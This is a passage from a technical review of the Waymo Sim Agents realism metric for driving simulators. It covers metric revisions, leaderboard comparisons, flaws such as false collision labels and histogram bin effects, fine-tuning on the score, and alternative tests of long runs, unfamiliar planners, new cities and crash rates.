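The second revision raised the score of the constant-velocity baseline, which was 0.287 in 2023. *BehaviorGPT* (2024), a paper on a simulator that entered the 2024 contest, reports 0.3985 for the same kind of baseline. The sub-score for angular acceleration rose from 0.035 to 0.439, though the baseline's cars never turn and so had presumably not become more realistic. The two baselines may not be identical, since their displacement errors differ slightly (7.9 and 7.5 metres), but that can't explain a change of this size.

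The weights had changed by then too. With the 2023 weights, the baseline's 2024 sub-scores would add up to only 0.362. About two-thirds of the increase therefore came from measuring the features differently and one-third from the new weights.

A small revision to the scoring metric can change a simulator's score by more than the gap between good simulators. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents*, list the older simulator TrafficBots V1.5 at 0.6988. Ahmadi and colleagues list it at 0.7167, because they recalculated older results with the 2025 weights and assumed a perfect red-light sub-score. This 0.018 difference is about four times the gap between first and last among the eight leading entries Pei and colleagues compare. Lu and colleagues present their table as a 2025 leaderboard ranking, but the TrafficBots score and some others appear to come from the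 2024 metrics.

A user comparing two simulators should check that both scores come from the same version of the metric. If the rollouts are still available, scoring them all again with the same code is safer. An old score can't be converted by formula, because the revised features have to be computed from the original tracks.

### The current top scores

SMART-R1 was first on the 2025 leaderboard when Pei and colleagues submitted it. They list these entries:

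| Simulator | Kinematic | Interactive | Map-based | Realism score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART-R1 | 0.4944 | 0.8110 | 0.9201 | 0.7858 |
| TrajTok | 0.4887 | 0.8116 | 0.9207 | 0.7852 |
| CLSFT | 0.4931 | 0.8106 | 0.9177 | 0.7846 |
| RLFTSim | 0.4893 | 0.8128 | 0.9164 | 0.7844 |
| comBOT | 0.4899 | 0.8102 | 0.9175 | 0.7837 |
| UniMM | 0.4914 | 0.8089 | 0.9161 | 0.7829 |
| SimFormer | 0.4920 | 0.8060 | 0.9167 | 0.7820 |
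| SMART | 0.4854 | 0.8089 | 0.9153 | 0.7814 |

SMART, the oldest of the series, divides driving into short standard movements and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. CLSFT trains SMART further in closed loop, by letting it drive and steering it back towards the recorded path. SMART-R1 and RLFTSim add reinforcement learning, using the realism score as the reward.

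In 2026, Ahmadi and colleagues reported a higher score of 0.7867 for a newer version of RLFTSim, but they assumed a perfect red-light sub-score. The same assumption raises TrajTok's score from its official 0.7852 to 0.7861, so RLFTSim's score without it is probably about 0.7858, level with SMART-R1. In their tests on the validation set, the standard error of such a score was about 0.0003, so the order of the top few entries is not very certain.

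In July 2026, SMART-R1 still ranked first in Lu and colleagues' comparison, with a score of 0.7855. They report 0.8330 for the logged oracle, which is 0.047 higher. Interactive features account for 0.021 of the gap, map-based features for 0.014 and kinematic features for 0.012. The oracle's score is consistent with the 2025 weights. If its off-road and red-light sub-scores are both 1, its map-based score implies a road-edge sub-score of 0.715, close to the 0.713 in 2023.

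PufferDrive, a driving simulator whose developers rewrote the test to run faster, provides another check on the oracle's score. In PufferDrive's *Waymo Open Sim Agent Challenge (WOSAC) benchmark*, the true future scores 0.833 on 10,000 validation scenarios and 0.832 on a smaller set of 229 without labelling errors. These aren't quite official scores, because PufferDrive's group scores add up to its totals only if the red-light feature is left out and the other weights are scaled up to compensate.

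CLSFT scores 0.795 on PufferDrive's larger set and 0.805 on the smaller one, compared with 0.7846 on Waymo's leaderboard. The choice of scenarios and features can therefore raise the same simulator's score by up to 0.02. PufferDrive's random policy scores 0.497, but it behaves very differently from Waymo's 2023 random baseline. It is about 19 metres from the recorded path on average, compared with 51 metres for Waymo's. Anyone who uses a "random" score as the bottom of the scale needs to know what kind of random behaviour produced it.

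### Generating the starting scene as well

The Sim Agents Challenge starts every rollout from a recorded scene, so it doesn't test whether a simulator can put road users in realistic places. Waymo added a second contest in 2025 to test this. According to Waymo's *Scenario Generation* page, entrants receive the map, the traffic signals, the AV's movement up to the start, and the number of vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists the scene should contain, but not their positions.

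The simulator must produce 32 versions of the scene. Each covers all 91 steps, including the first 1.1 seconds, and gives every road user a position, a box size and a path. The public test files contain the real starting positions, but entrants must ignore them. Waymo checks whether entries copy these positions and may disqualify those that do.

The scoring had to change because a generated car doesn't correspond to any particular car in the recording. The Sim Agents Challenge uses a separate histogram for each road user, but this contest uses a single histogram for all road users in the scene. If the recording shows a fast car and a slow one, the simulator can generate them in either order without affecting the score.

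This also makes the test less strict about which road user does what. If the recording has one car driving at 12 metres per second on a main road and another at 4 metres per second in a side street, a simulator that swapped their speeds would produce the same speed histogram for the whole scene. The swap might still lower other sub-scores, for example if the faster car left the road at a bend.

The starting positions also affect the map-based score. If many recorded cars are in car parks, which the map doesn't count as road, a simulator that places every car on the road will have the wrong share of cars off-road before any car moves. A developer who always starts from recorded scenes can ignore this contest, but one whose simulator generates its own scenes needs a test of this kind.

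### Adapting the test to Argoverse 2

The general method would work on Argoverse 2, because it needs only recorded tracks, a map and a simulator that can run many times from the same starting point. Montali and colleagues list Argoverse 2 only as a forecasting benchmark, and it is unclear whether anyone has since published a version of the Sim Agents test for it. Adapting the test would require several changes.

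The simplest way to apply the score to Argoverse 2 is to remove the red-light feature, since the dataset has no signal data. Dividing the other weights by 0.95 makes them add up to 1 again. Collisions and off-road driving would then have weights of about 0.263 each, distance to the nearest object and time to collision 0.105 each, and the remaining five features 0.053 each. The test would no longer measure whether drivers obey the lights, but it would still penalise some of the consequences of running them, such as collisions at junctions.

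The missing box sizes are a harder problem, because the three interactive features depend on them and would make up 47 per cent of the total. Assumed sizes would make some recorded cars appear to collide. Scoring the logged oracle can't expose this error, because the oracle repeats the false collisions and gets full marks for them. But a simulator that correctly keeps the cars apart will get a sub-score close to 0 for each false collision. The collision feature should therefore exclude road users whose recorded boxes overlap. Reporting the total with and without the interactive features would show how much a result depends on the assumed sizes.

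With a six-second future, each road user would have 32 × 60 = 1,920 values per feature, which is still enough for a histogram. But if 4 per cent of simulated cars collide within eight seconds and the risk is constant over time, only about 3 per cent will collide within six. That difference alone would raise the realism score by roughly 0.0026, more than half the gap between SMART-R1 and SMART on Waymo's leaderboard.

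The developer should score only the focal and scored agents, and has to choose how much of the five-second past to provide. Giving the simulator all of it is reasonable to find out how well it can do. To compare the results with Waymo results, the developer should cut the past to 1.1 seconds.

Accelerations should be calculated from the recorded velocities to limit measurement noise. The simulator should supply velocities in the same form, or the test will compare two different quantities. The histogram bins should be wide enough that the remaining noise doesn't move many values between bins.

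None of Waymo's published scores would apply to the new test. The developer would have to run a constant-velocity baseline and the logged oracle on the same Argoverse 2 scenarios to find the useful range of scores. PufferDrive's code could be a starting point, since it accepts tracks from other simulators and scores 100 scenarios in under a minute, but it is designed for recordings of Waymo's length.

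A developer can check the adapted test on Waymo's validation data, where the true box sizes and signals are known. The developer would score several simulators with the full method, then replace the box sizes with assumed ones, remove the signals, cut the future to six seconds and score them again. If the simulators rank in the same order both times, the adapted test is probably good enough to rank them on Argoverse 2. Otherwise, the developer can repeat the comparison with one change at a time to find which of the missing data the ranking depends on.

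## Interpreting a realism score

Two simulators with the same realism score can produce very different driving, and a simulator whose drivers rarely crash can score worse than one whose drivers crash more often. One reason is that collisions and off-road driving account for half of the score's weight, and the Waymo recordings contain many false examples of both.

### Adding collisions to a perfect entry

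Cornelisse tested the score by taking a perfect entry and degrading it. The tests used a cleaned set of Waymo scenarios in which no recorded road user collides or leaves the road. On these scenarios, 32 copies of the true future scored 0.820 and a random policy scored 0.454.

Cornelisse then marked some road users as having collided, without moving them. Adding one collision to every rollout lowered the score from 0.82 to 0.57. But adding collisions to only one rollout barely changed the score, even with a collision at every time step.

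Both results follow from the yes-or-no treatment of collisions, which ignores how often or how hard a road user hits something. If the recorded road user never collides and the simulated one collides in $k$ of the 32 rollouts, the collision sub-score falls by $k/32$. With the weight of 0.25, the loss in the total is

$$0.25 \times \frac{k}{32}$$

If the car collides in every rollout, $k$ is 32 and the loss is 0.25, the same drop Cornelisse found. If it collides in only one, the loss is 0.008, whether it touches another car once or stays in contact for eight seconds. In a real simulation the losses would be slightly larger, because a collision also changes the distance to the nearest object.

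Counting each rollout once is reasonable for estimating how often drivers crash, since crash statistics also count each crash once. But a scrape in a car park then counts as much toward the score as a crash at 50 kilometres per hour. Developers who care about severity have to measure it separately, for example by the change in a car's speed on impact.

### Removing every recorded mistake

In another experiment, Cornelisse removed collisions instead of adding them. It used 5,000 random, uncleaned training scenarios, in which 4.2 per cent of the recorded tracks contain an apparent collision and 16.3 per cent go off the road. The simulated road users followed the recorded paths exactly, but Cornelisse set all their collision and off-road flags to "no". They therefore represented drivers who behave just like the recorded people but never collide or leave the road. They scored only 0.72, which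 would have put them 35th of 36 on the leaderboard.

The true future with its flags left in scores 0.829 on uncleaned validation scenarios, according to Ahmadi and colleagues, so removing the flags costs about 0.11. That seems a lot for such small percentages. The likely reason is that their formula averages logarithms over all the scored road users in a scene, so one mismatch pulls down the whole scene. Suppose a scene has five scored road users and the recording wrongly shows one of them colliding. A simulator that never has collisions matches the other four perfectly, but gives the false collision a probability of only about 0.003, which comes entirely from the 0.1 added to each bin. The collision sub-score for the scene is

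$$(1^4 \times 0.003)^{1/5} \approx 0.31$$

and the scene's total falls by 0.17. An ordinary average over the five would have cost only 0.05.

With five scored road users per scene, the two rates would lower the realism score by about 0.05 on average if the flags always affected everyone in a scene together, and by about 0.15 if they affected road users independently. The actual reduction is between these figures.

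Most of the lost score must come from off-road driving, which is nearly four times as common in these recordings as collisions. Some of that driving may be real, and a simulator that never leaves the road should score lower for failing to reproduce it. The 0.72 therefore doesn't only reflect a penalty for ignoring bad labels. The ranking is also approximate because the leaderboard uses different scenarios, but the leading entries score more than 0.06 higher, a gap too large for the choice of scenarios to explain.

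*Do LLM Modules Generalize?* (2025), a study that applies methods from language models to driving, reports the same problem with the 2024 metrics. It found that in scenes with faulty recordings, a model that collided more could score higher than versions designed to avoid collisions. According to the study, the organisers planned to revise the scoring for 2025. But the two changes Waymo lists for that version concern red lights and time to collision, so the problem probably remains.

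*Optimization-Guided Diffusion for Interactive Scene Generation* (2025) cites the 0.72 result as a reason to treat the realism score as a supplementary measure. Its main measure is the share of generated scenes that are physically plausible.

### Whether simulated drivers should crash

Montali and colleagues argue that realistic traffic includes distracted drivers, so minimising collisions could amount to "trimming the tail of the distribution". CAD, one of the 2023 entries, generated complete futures and replaced those that contained collisions. Montali and colleagues warn that a method like this can also discard collisions the AV caused, which makes the AV look safer than it is.

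Cornelisse replies that the Waymo recordings show ordinary driving, so nearly all the collisions in them are labelling errors. Beyond a certain point, a simulator raises its score by copying those errors. Cornelisse would instead set hard limits on collisions and off-road driving in ordinary driving, and measure separately how humanlike the driving is.

The view of Montali and colleagues suits a developer who uses simulated traffic to test the safety of new AV software, since simulated drivers who always avoid a crash would hide the AV's mistakes. Cornelisse mainly judges a driving policy that has to reach a destination while blending in with people. Such a policy should crash less often than people do, so it makes sense to count its collisions as failures.

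Montali and colleagues are right that, for safety testing, simulated drivers should crash about as often as real ones. But the Waymo recordings can't be used to check this, because they contain too few real crashes and too many apparent crashes that never happened. The collision sub-score is still useful for finding simulators whose drivers crash far too often.

The reasons given for the weights also mix the two aims. Montali and colleagues originally gave collisions and off-road driving double weight to promote safety, even though the sub-scores measure agreement with the recordings. Each now has five times the weight of speed. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026), whose authors include Cornelisse and Shimon Whiteson, one of the benchmark's designers, defends the double weight on the grounds that human drivers almost never collide or leave the road, so both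 are clear signs of unrealistic driving. This argument is good for clean recordings but hard to apply to recordings with so many apparent road departures.

### Lost timing and jumps between bins

Because the histograms pool all 80 time steps, a simulated driver can do the right things at the wrong time without lowering its score. Suppose a recorded car passes a pedestrian waiting at a crosswalk at 4 metres per second for four seconds, then drives at 12 metres per second for four more. A simulated car does the reverse, passing the pedestrian at the higher speed. Ignoring the moments when they change speed, the two cars have identical speed histograms, and both travel 64 metres. The simulated car gets the highest possible speed sub-score even though it is 32 metres ahead of the recorded one after four seconds. If the pedestrian stays on the kerb, there is no collision to penalise either.

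The same applies to collisions. Cornelisse points out that if the recording has one false collision early on, a simulated car that collides at every step scores higher than one that never collides.

A test of timing could measure the delay between a reaction and the event that prompts it, such as the car in front starting to brake, without requiring the reaction to happen at the exact moment it did in the recording.

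The score also depends on which histogram bin a value falls in, so a small error that crosses a bin edge can lower it, while a much larger error within the correct bin does not. Suppose one bin for the distance to the nearest object ends at 2 metres. If a recorded car waits 1.99 metres behind another for eight seconds, and the simulated car waits 2.01 metres behind it in every rollout, none of the 2,560 simulated values is in the recorded bin. The sub-score is then close to 0 instead of 1 and the car's total falls by 0.10, even though the 2-centimetre difference is about the size of the measurement noise in Waymo's tracks.

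Cornelisse found such jumps in real Waymo data but is unsure how much they affect final scores. Over thousands of scenarios, the jumps should affect most simulators about equally, especially if the rollouts vary enough to fill several bins. In a private test on a few dozen scenarios, they could easily change which simulator scores highest. Cornelisse recommends smoothing the histograms, which would reduce this risk.

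### Small differences at the top

The realism scores of the eight leading entries that Pei and colleagues compare differ by at most 0.0044. A simulator's score could fall by that much if each road user who should not collide did so in one more rollout out of every 57. Cornelisse warns that such close scores make the benchmark look saturated even though the simulators may behave quite differently from one scenario to another.

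The component scores show some of these differences. RLFTSim has the best collision sub-score of the eight, 0.9755, but is fourth overall. comBOT, which combines CLSFT with a second model of driver behaviour, scores 0.9630 for red-light violations, about twice as far from a perfect match as SMART-R1's 0.9817. Because red lights have a weight of only 0.05, this gap lowers comBOT's overall score by less than 0.001. A developer testing an AV at junctions might give red-light violations much more weight.

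A difference in realism scores can be statistically reliable and still too small to matter. Ahmadi and colleagues compared two versions of their training method scenario by scenario on the whole validation set. The versions scored 0.7830 and 0.7821, and the difference was significant at the 0.001 level. This is good evidence that one version scores higher, but it doesn't mean an AV developer would notice any difference in the simulated traffic.

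Cornelisse suggests dividing each model's score by the score the true future gets on the same scenarios. This makes results from different sets of scenarios easier to compare, but the leading models remain close together. With 0.833 as the reference, SMART-R1 gets 94.3 per cent and the original SMART gets 93.8.

### A higher score with more collisions

*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared realism with collision rates on 10,000 held-out Waymo scenarios. One model, CLSFT, learned from the full Waymo training set. The others learned by self-play, in which copies of a model drive together in simulation. They received a reward for reaching a destination and a penalty for colliding or leaving the road, and trained for the equivalent of about 63 years.

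Self-play can produce safe driving that no person would recognise as normal. Regularised self-play is meant to prevent this by penalising the self-play model when its actions differ from those of a small model trained to imitate 30 minutes of human driving.

| | CLSFT | Regularised self-play | Self-play alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism score | 0.755 | 0.725 | 0.680 |
| Collisions when the model drives everyone | 6.1% | 0.2% | 1.0% |
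| At-fault collisions when it drives only the AV | 1.6% | 0.7% | 2.1% |

The last row uses log replay. A collision counts as the AV's fault if the AV was moving towards something in front of it, which excludes most cases where a replayed car hits the AV from behind.

CLSFT had the highest realism score, but it collided 30 times as often as regularised self-play when each model controlled every road user. Some of that difference may not reflect dangerous driving. CLSFT imitates the Waymo recordings, so it may reproduce some of their false overlaps. The self-play models are also given each recorded road user's final position as a destination, while CLSFT has to predict where road users are going.

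The at-fault rates are a fairer comparison, and CLSFT's is still more than twice that of regularised self-play. But this advantage almost disappears in the 200 scenarios where the AV's path crossed those of other road users most often. There, the regularised models had at-fault rates of 2.1 to 2.8 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for CLSFT. The study is therefore good evidence that a higher realism score doesn't guarantee fewer collisions, but weaker evidence that regularised self-play is safer in difficult traffic.

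Much of CLSFT's lead probably comes from how its cars move. PufferDrive reports total scores of 0.805 for CLSFT and 0.737 for an unregularised self-play model on 229 clean scenarios, along with their group scores. Kinematic features such as speed and acceleration account for about two-thirds of the difference, and map-based features for only about 5 per cent.

Between the two self-play models, a higher realism score did go with more human driving. Adding regularisation raised the score from 0.680 to 0.725. Without regularisation, the AV rushed to its destination in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for the regularised model. Regularisation also reduced the AV's average distance ahead of or behind its recorded position, measured along the route, from 13.3 metres to 5.6. The regularised model's crashes were less severe, with only 2.0 per cent changing the AV's speed by more than 15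 miles per hour, compared with 23.3 per cent for self-play alone.

### Training on the score

SMART-R1 and RLFTSim use the realism score as the reward when they fine-tune a SMART model. A high score from such a model is weaker evidence of general realism, because the model may have improved only on the features that the score measures.

For SMART-R1, Pei and colleagues calculate the official score for each simulated scene and subtract 0.77, roughly the model's average score. Training then makes the behaviour in scenes that score above 0.77 more likely and the behaviour in lower-scoring scenes less likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, and a final round of imitation training brings it back towards the recordings.

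In tests on 2 per cent of the validation set, the score was 0.7734 after the first round of fine-tuning by imitation, 0.7740 after reinforcement learning and 0.7746 after the final round. If scores vary as much as they did for Ahmadi and colleagues, the standard error on so few scenarios is about 0.002, so chance may explain part of these gains. Training on the score can also lower it, as three standard reinforcement learning methods did, to between 0.7611 and 0.7701.

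On the official test set, SMART-R1 scored 0.0012 higher than CLSFT, and about 60 per cent of that gain came from the off-road sub-score. Pei and colleagues don't report raw collision or off-road rates, so it is unclear whether SMART-R1's drivers leave the road less often or just match the recordings more closely. The only measure they report outside the score, minADE, did not change consistently. It rose from 1.398 to 1.419 metres in the small validation test, but on the official test it was lower for SMART-R1 (1.289 metres) than for CLSFT (1.307 metres).

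RLFTSim uses the score differently. The official metric gives one score to a whole set of rollouts, which doesn't show which of them were good. Ahmadi and colleagues therefore remove each rollout in turn and score the rest. If $M_{-i}$ is the score without rollout $i$, and there are $N$ rollouts, the reward for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} M_{-j} - M_{-i}$$

Suppose there are four rollouts, and removing each in turn leaves scores of 0.77, 0.78, 0.78 and 0.79. Subtracting each score from the average, 0.78, gives rewards of 0.01, 0, 0 and −0.01. The first rollout gets the highest reward because the set scores lowest without it.

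Ahmadi and colleagues also trained a version with a simpler reward for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The table shows results on about 8,800 validation scenarios.

| Reward | Realism score | Collisions | Off-road driving | minADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SMART) | 0.7769 | 5.67% | 15.14% | 1.30 m |
| Realism score | 0.7818 | 4.53% | 14.71% | 1.31 m |
| Avoiding collisions and staying on the road | 0.7769 | 4.51% | 13.95% | 1.36 m |

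Training on the realism score reduced collisions by a fifth and hardly changed minADE. The simpler reward reduced collisions just as much and off-road driving even more, but didn't improve the realism score. On the full validation set, the score fell to 0.7786, from the original model's 0.7804. This may be because 16.3 per cent of the recorded tracks in Cornelisse's sample went off the road, so a simulator moves further from the recorded rate if its drivers leave the road less often than the original SMART's did.

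These results give no sign that RLFTSim raised its score at the expense of sensible driving. But collisions and off-road driving are part of the score, so they are not an independent check. Ahmadi and colleagues call the score a proxy for realism and suggest that it may have levelled off partly because of its own flaws. A better check would use something the score does not measure, such as the severity of collisions or how soon drivers react when the car ahead brakes.

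### Checking a published score

The same model can get very different scores in different tests. CLSFT's range from 0.755 in the self-play study to 0.805 on PufferDrive's cleaned scenarios. Before relying on a score, a reader should look for five things:

- Metric version: scores from different versions are not comparable, and Waymo's current leaderboard uses the 2025 one.
- Data split: the scenarios may come from the training, validation or test set. The authors may also have used only a small sample or removed scenarios with labelling errors.
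- Reference scores: the true future and a simple baseline should have scores from the same code on the same scenarios.
- Component scores: these show whether a simulator does well on the features that matter for its intended use, including those with little weight.
- Raw collision rate: the recorded tracks need a rate from the same code, since many of their collisions are false. The official evaluator reports event rates for all valid road users, but *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* warns that parked cars with noisy or already overlapping boxes can distort such rates. A separate rate for moving road users avoids much of this problem.

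## Further tests: longer runs, unfamiliar planners and other data

The Sim Agents Challenge runs each scene for eight seconds, adds no new traffic, and lets the entrant control the AV. It therefore can't show whether simulated traffic stays realistic for several minutes, responds properly to someone else's driving software, or crashes as often as real traffic. Earlier surveys of the field also left out long-run stability and responses to a changed AV, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026). Newer tests address some of these questions, and they show that traffic models with nearly equal realism scores can give different results about which driving software is better.

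### Longer runs

Errors that have little effect over eight seconds can make a simulation unrealistic when it runs for several minutes. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* reports that 3.13 per cent of the moving road users simulated by SMART collided within eight seconds. If the risk stayed constant, about 21 per cent would collide within a minute ($1 - (1 - 0.0313)^{60/8}$). The share would be higher if errors built up over time.

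*Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (Liang, 2025) compares learned simulators with SUMO, a traffic simulator in which cars obey fixed rules for following, changing lanes and giving way. Liang converted Waymo scenes to SUMO's road format, chose a plausible route for each car and filled in missing traffic signals. The realism scores in the table use the 2024 metrics.

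| Simulator | Realism score, 8 s | minADE, 8 s | Collision rate, 60 s | Off-road rate, 60 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMART | 0.751 | 1.54 m | 0.35% | 2.06% |
| TrafficBots V1.5 | 0.699 | 1.88 m | 25.07% | 15.26% |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 5.83 m | 0.47% | 0.73% |

SUMO, with fewer than 100 adjustable parameters, reached 87 per cent of the score of SMART, which has 8 million. That percentage overstates how close SUMO is to SMART, because even a constant-velocity baseline scores about 0.40 on these metrics. SUMO's improvement over that baseline is about 72 per cent of SMART's.

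TrafficBots beat SUMO over eight seconds but did far worse over 60, so a short test can miss serious instability. SUMO and SMART are harder to rank, because SMART collided slightly less often but left the road almost three times as often. SUMO's off-road rate is low partly because it keeps cars on a network of lanes, and Liang immobilized many of the cars that didn't fit this network.

Liang's rates are useful only for comparing these three simulators. SMART's collision rate over 60 seconds is about a ninth of the eight-second rate in the other paper, so the two papers must count collisions differently. Liang also gives no collision rates for the recorded traffic, so readers can't tell how many of the collisions are false.

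Collision and off-road rates don't measure traffic flow. To test that, a developer could simulate an hour of cars arriving at a junction at the recorded rate, then compare queue lengths, waiting times and the number of cars that pass on each green light with real figures. Those figures would have to come from a roadside camera or a drone that records one place for a long time, because Waymo's longest recordings last 20 seconds.

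### Checking all moving road users

*Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* also compares the overall behaviour of moving road users with the recordings. Its measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. If $p$ is the recorded distribution of a feature such as speed, $q$ is the simulated one and $m$ is their average, the distance is

$$\text{JSD}(p,q) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{KL}(q \,\|\, m)}$$

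where $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence. The distance is zero if the two distributions are identical.

The paper uses these measures to test CRAFT, an add-on that rates a simulator's possible next moves and makes the unreasonable ones less likely. The table shows CLSFT with and without CRAFT. A signal violation here means running a red light or staying stopped at a green one.

| | Recorded traffic | CLSFT | CLSFT with CRAFT |
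|---|---|---|---|
| JSD for speed, × 100 | 0 | 1.02 | 0.92 |
| JSD for turning rate, × 100 | 0 | 2.96 | 2.20 |
| JSD for distance to nearest road user, × 100 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Moving road users that collide | 0.56% | 3.41% | 2.46% |
| Scenes with a collision | 5.2% | 15.7% | 10.8% |
| Scenes with a signal violation | 20.7% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Realism score | – | 0.765 | 0.719 |

A fifth of the recorded scenes contain an apparent signal violation, so a simulator with none would not match the recordings. CRAFT brought CLSFT closer to the recorded traffic on five of the six measures. The lower violation rates are less surprising, though, because CRAFT had learned from examples of the same violations.

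The realism score fell by 0.046, which the paper attributes to gaps in the recordings. In its example, a recorded car slows down, probably for something that the AV's sensors couldn't see, and disappears from the data after about four seconds. CLSFT copied the braking and stopped for no reason in the middle of an empty road, yet it scored 0.612. CRAFT sensibly kept the car moving and scored 0.510.

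The example shows a flaw in the score, but CRAFT probably also scored worse because its rollouts vary too little. With CRAFT, the average error over all rollouts was 3.55 metres and the error of the best rollout was 3.34 metres, so the rollouts must be very similar to each other. Without CRAFT, the figures were 3.88 and 1.99 metres. The Jensen-Shannon distances can't detect this loss of variety because they pool road users from all scenes.

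### Traffic that meets an unfamiliar planner

*Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tested five planners with eight kinds of traffic, using 1,000 random Waymo scenarios and 1,000 highly interactive ones. A planner scores zero on a scenario if it causes a collision, leaves the road or misses its destination. Otherwise, its score depends on comfort and how well it keeps to its lane.

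The scores of two planners show how much the traffic matters. PDM is a rule-based planner that considers 15 ways of following its lane and picks the best, but it can't change lanes. PPO, named after its training algorithm, learned by self-play. The table gives their scores out of 100 on the random scenarios and each traffic model's realism score on the 2024 metrics.

| Traffic | Realism score | PDM | PPO |
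|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 0.67 | 63.9 | 58.1 |
| PPO | 0.64 | 67.1 | 64.6 |
| SMART | 0.74 | 61.1 | 56.8 |
| Log replay | 0.80 | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Aggressive | 0.69 | 55.4 | 58.0 |
| Normal | 0.70 | 53.6 | 55.3 |
| Cautious | 0.68 | 47.7 | 52.3 |
| Mixture of the last three styles | 0.69 | 51.6 | 55.4 |

PDM does better than PPO in the first four kinds of traffic and worse in the last four. The IDM and the cautious drivers have almost the same realism score, but PDM beats PPO by 6 points with the IDM and loses by 5 with the cautious drivers. A developer who used only one of them would not know that the other reverses the ranking.

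The last four rows all use one network, so they are not independent evidence for PPO. Distelzweig and colleagues trained that network, also by self-play, and then set it to different driving styles. The simulation had no traffic lights or stop signs, and pedestrians and cyclists repeated their recorded paths.

Some results held in all eight kinds of traffic. On the random scenarios, a hybrid that uses PDM until all of PDM's options fail, then switches to PPO, always had the highest score. On the interactive scenarios, PPO always beat PDM, by 16 to 32 points. A developer comparing two versions of driving software can likewise test both with several traffic models and trust a result more if it doesn't depend on which model is used.

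Even a consistent ranking doesn't show that simulated drivers respond to the AV as people would. A company with its own logs could test this more directly by recording traffic at the same junctions before and after an update to the AV's software. It would train sim agents on the earlier recordings, then have them control all the other road users while the simulated AV follows the updated AV's recorded path. It could then compare how soon and how hard the simulated and recorded drivers behind the AV brake.

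### New cities

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* tests how well a driving model trained in Boston works in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It uses nuPlan recordings, with 800 Singapore scenarios for testing. The researchers also trained the Boston model further by self-play on Singapore's maps, with realistic speed limits and traffic density but no recordings of local drivers. A penalty discouraged the model from straying too far from what it learned in Boston.

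| Model | Reached destination | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 19.5% | 0.615 |
| Boston model, unchanged | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of 3,200 Singapore recordings | 55.5% | 0.701 |
| Boston model after practice on Singapore maps | 87.3–94.3% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, with movements rounded to the model's steps | 88.3% | 0.806 |

The unchanged model's realism score was only 0.065 above the constant-velocity baseline. The model struggled mostly with the road layout, leaving the road in 36.0 per cent of attempts and colliding in 3.9 per cent. After practice on the maps, those figures fell to 0.9 and 0.7 per cent. Further self-play in Boston helped much less, so the local map was important.

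Maps don't show local customs, such as when drivers let others in, and the researchers list this as a limitation. The results therefore show that a model can learn to use unfamiliar roads without local recordings, but they are weaker evidence of how it deals with unfamiliar drivers.

A local test of this kind needs little data. The 800 test scenarios last nine seconds each, or two hours in total. The standard error of a realism score on that many scenarios is probably about 0.002, far smaller than the differences in the table. But realism scores aren't comparable between cities, so each city needs its own baseline and its own score for the recorded future.

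Argoverse 2 labels each scenario with its city, so a developer can run a similar test with it, for example by keeping Miami for testing and training on the other five cities.

### Crash rates

SUMO's designers built it to avoid accidents, so its crash rate can't show how safe a planner is. *Distributionally Consistent Simulation of Naturalistic Driving Environment for Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2021) reports that a simple simulated AV drove about 1.2 million miles in SUMO without a crash, but had 276 crashes over the same distance in a simulator based on recorded driving. The second result is about 220 crashes per million miles, more than 50 times the human rate of police-reported crashes, so a simulator that does produce crashes may produce far too many.

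The closest match between simulated and real crash rates comes from NeuralNDE, a simulator of a busy roundabout in Ann Arbor, Michigan. Yan, Zou and colleagues trained it on vehicle tracks from roadside sensors (*Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, 2023). New vehicles arrive at the recorded rate, and each run lasts up to an hour. Over about 15,000 simulated hours, NeuralNDE had 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 at the real roundabout.

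Yan and colleagues adjusted the simulator to produce this agreement, which makes it weaker evidence of realism. When NeuralNDE predicts that two vehicles will come into conflict, it usually corrects their movements but sometimes lets the dangerous behaviour continue. Yan and colleagues set the probability of letting it continue to fit real crash statistics, including the crash rate and the mix of crash types. The simulator also reproduced how severe the crashes were and how narrowly vehicles missed each other, which is better evidence if the adjustment didn't also use data on them.

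A stronger test would adjust the simulator to match one period or roundabout and then predict the crash rate in another. It would still need many recorded crashes, because even with 30, the margin of error on the real rate is about 36 per cent. The real rate at this roundabout is about 195 crashes per million miles, or 48 times the average human rate used earlier, so the rate at one junction can be a very poor estimate of the rate across a whole city.

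Yan and colleagues also modelled a German roundabout from rounD's drone recordings, but only for normal driving. The recordings show everyone at the junction, including the cars that a driver is waiting for, so the researchers could compare the gaps at which simulated and real drivers give way.

Researchers can also combine motion recordings with crash records. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses Waymo's motion data and an American study of 100 cars to set how drivers normally follow each other. It uses five years of Michigan crash records to set how often drivers make dangerous mistakes, because the Waymo dataset is too small to estimate a crash rate.

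### Invented crashes

Researchers can also generate crashes to test how a planner handles danger. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) made more than 4,000 crash and near-crash scenarios from ordinary recordings in nuScenes. They based the moments before impact on reconstructed real crashes and the mix of crash types on US government statistics.

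The scenarios separated five planners much more clearly than the original recordings did, widening the gap between the best and worst from 0.08 to 0.58 on a common scale. But the generated drivers still react too little. Emergency braking or swerving takes up 22 per cent of the generated crash sequences, compared with 32 per cent of the real ones, so some scenarios may be harder to escape than real danger.

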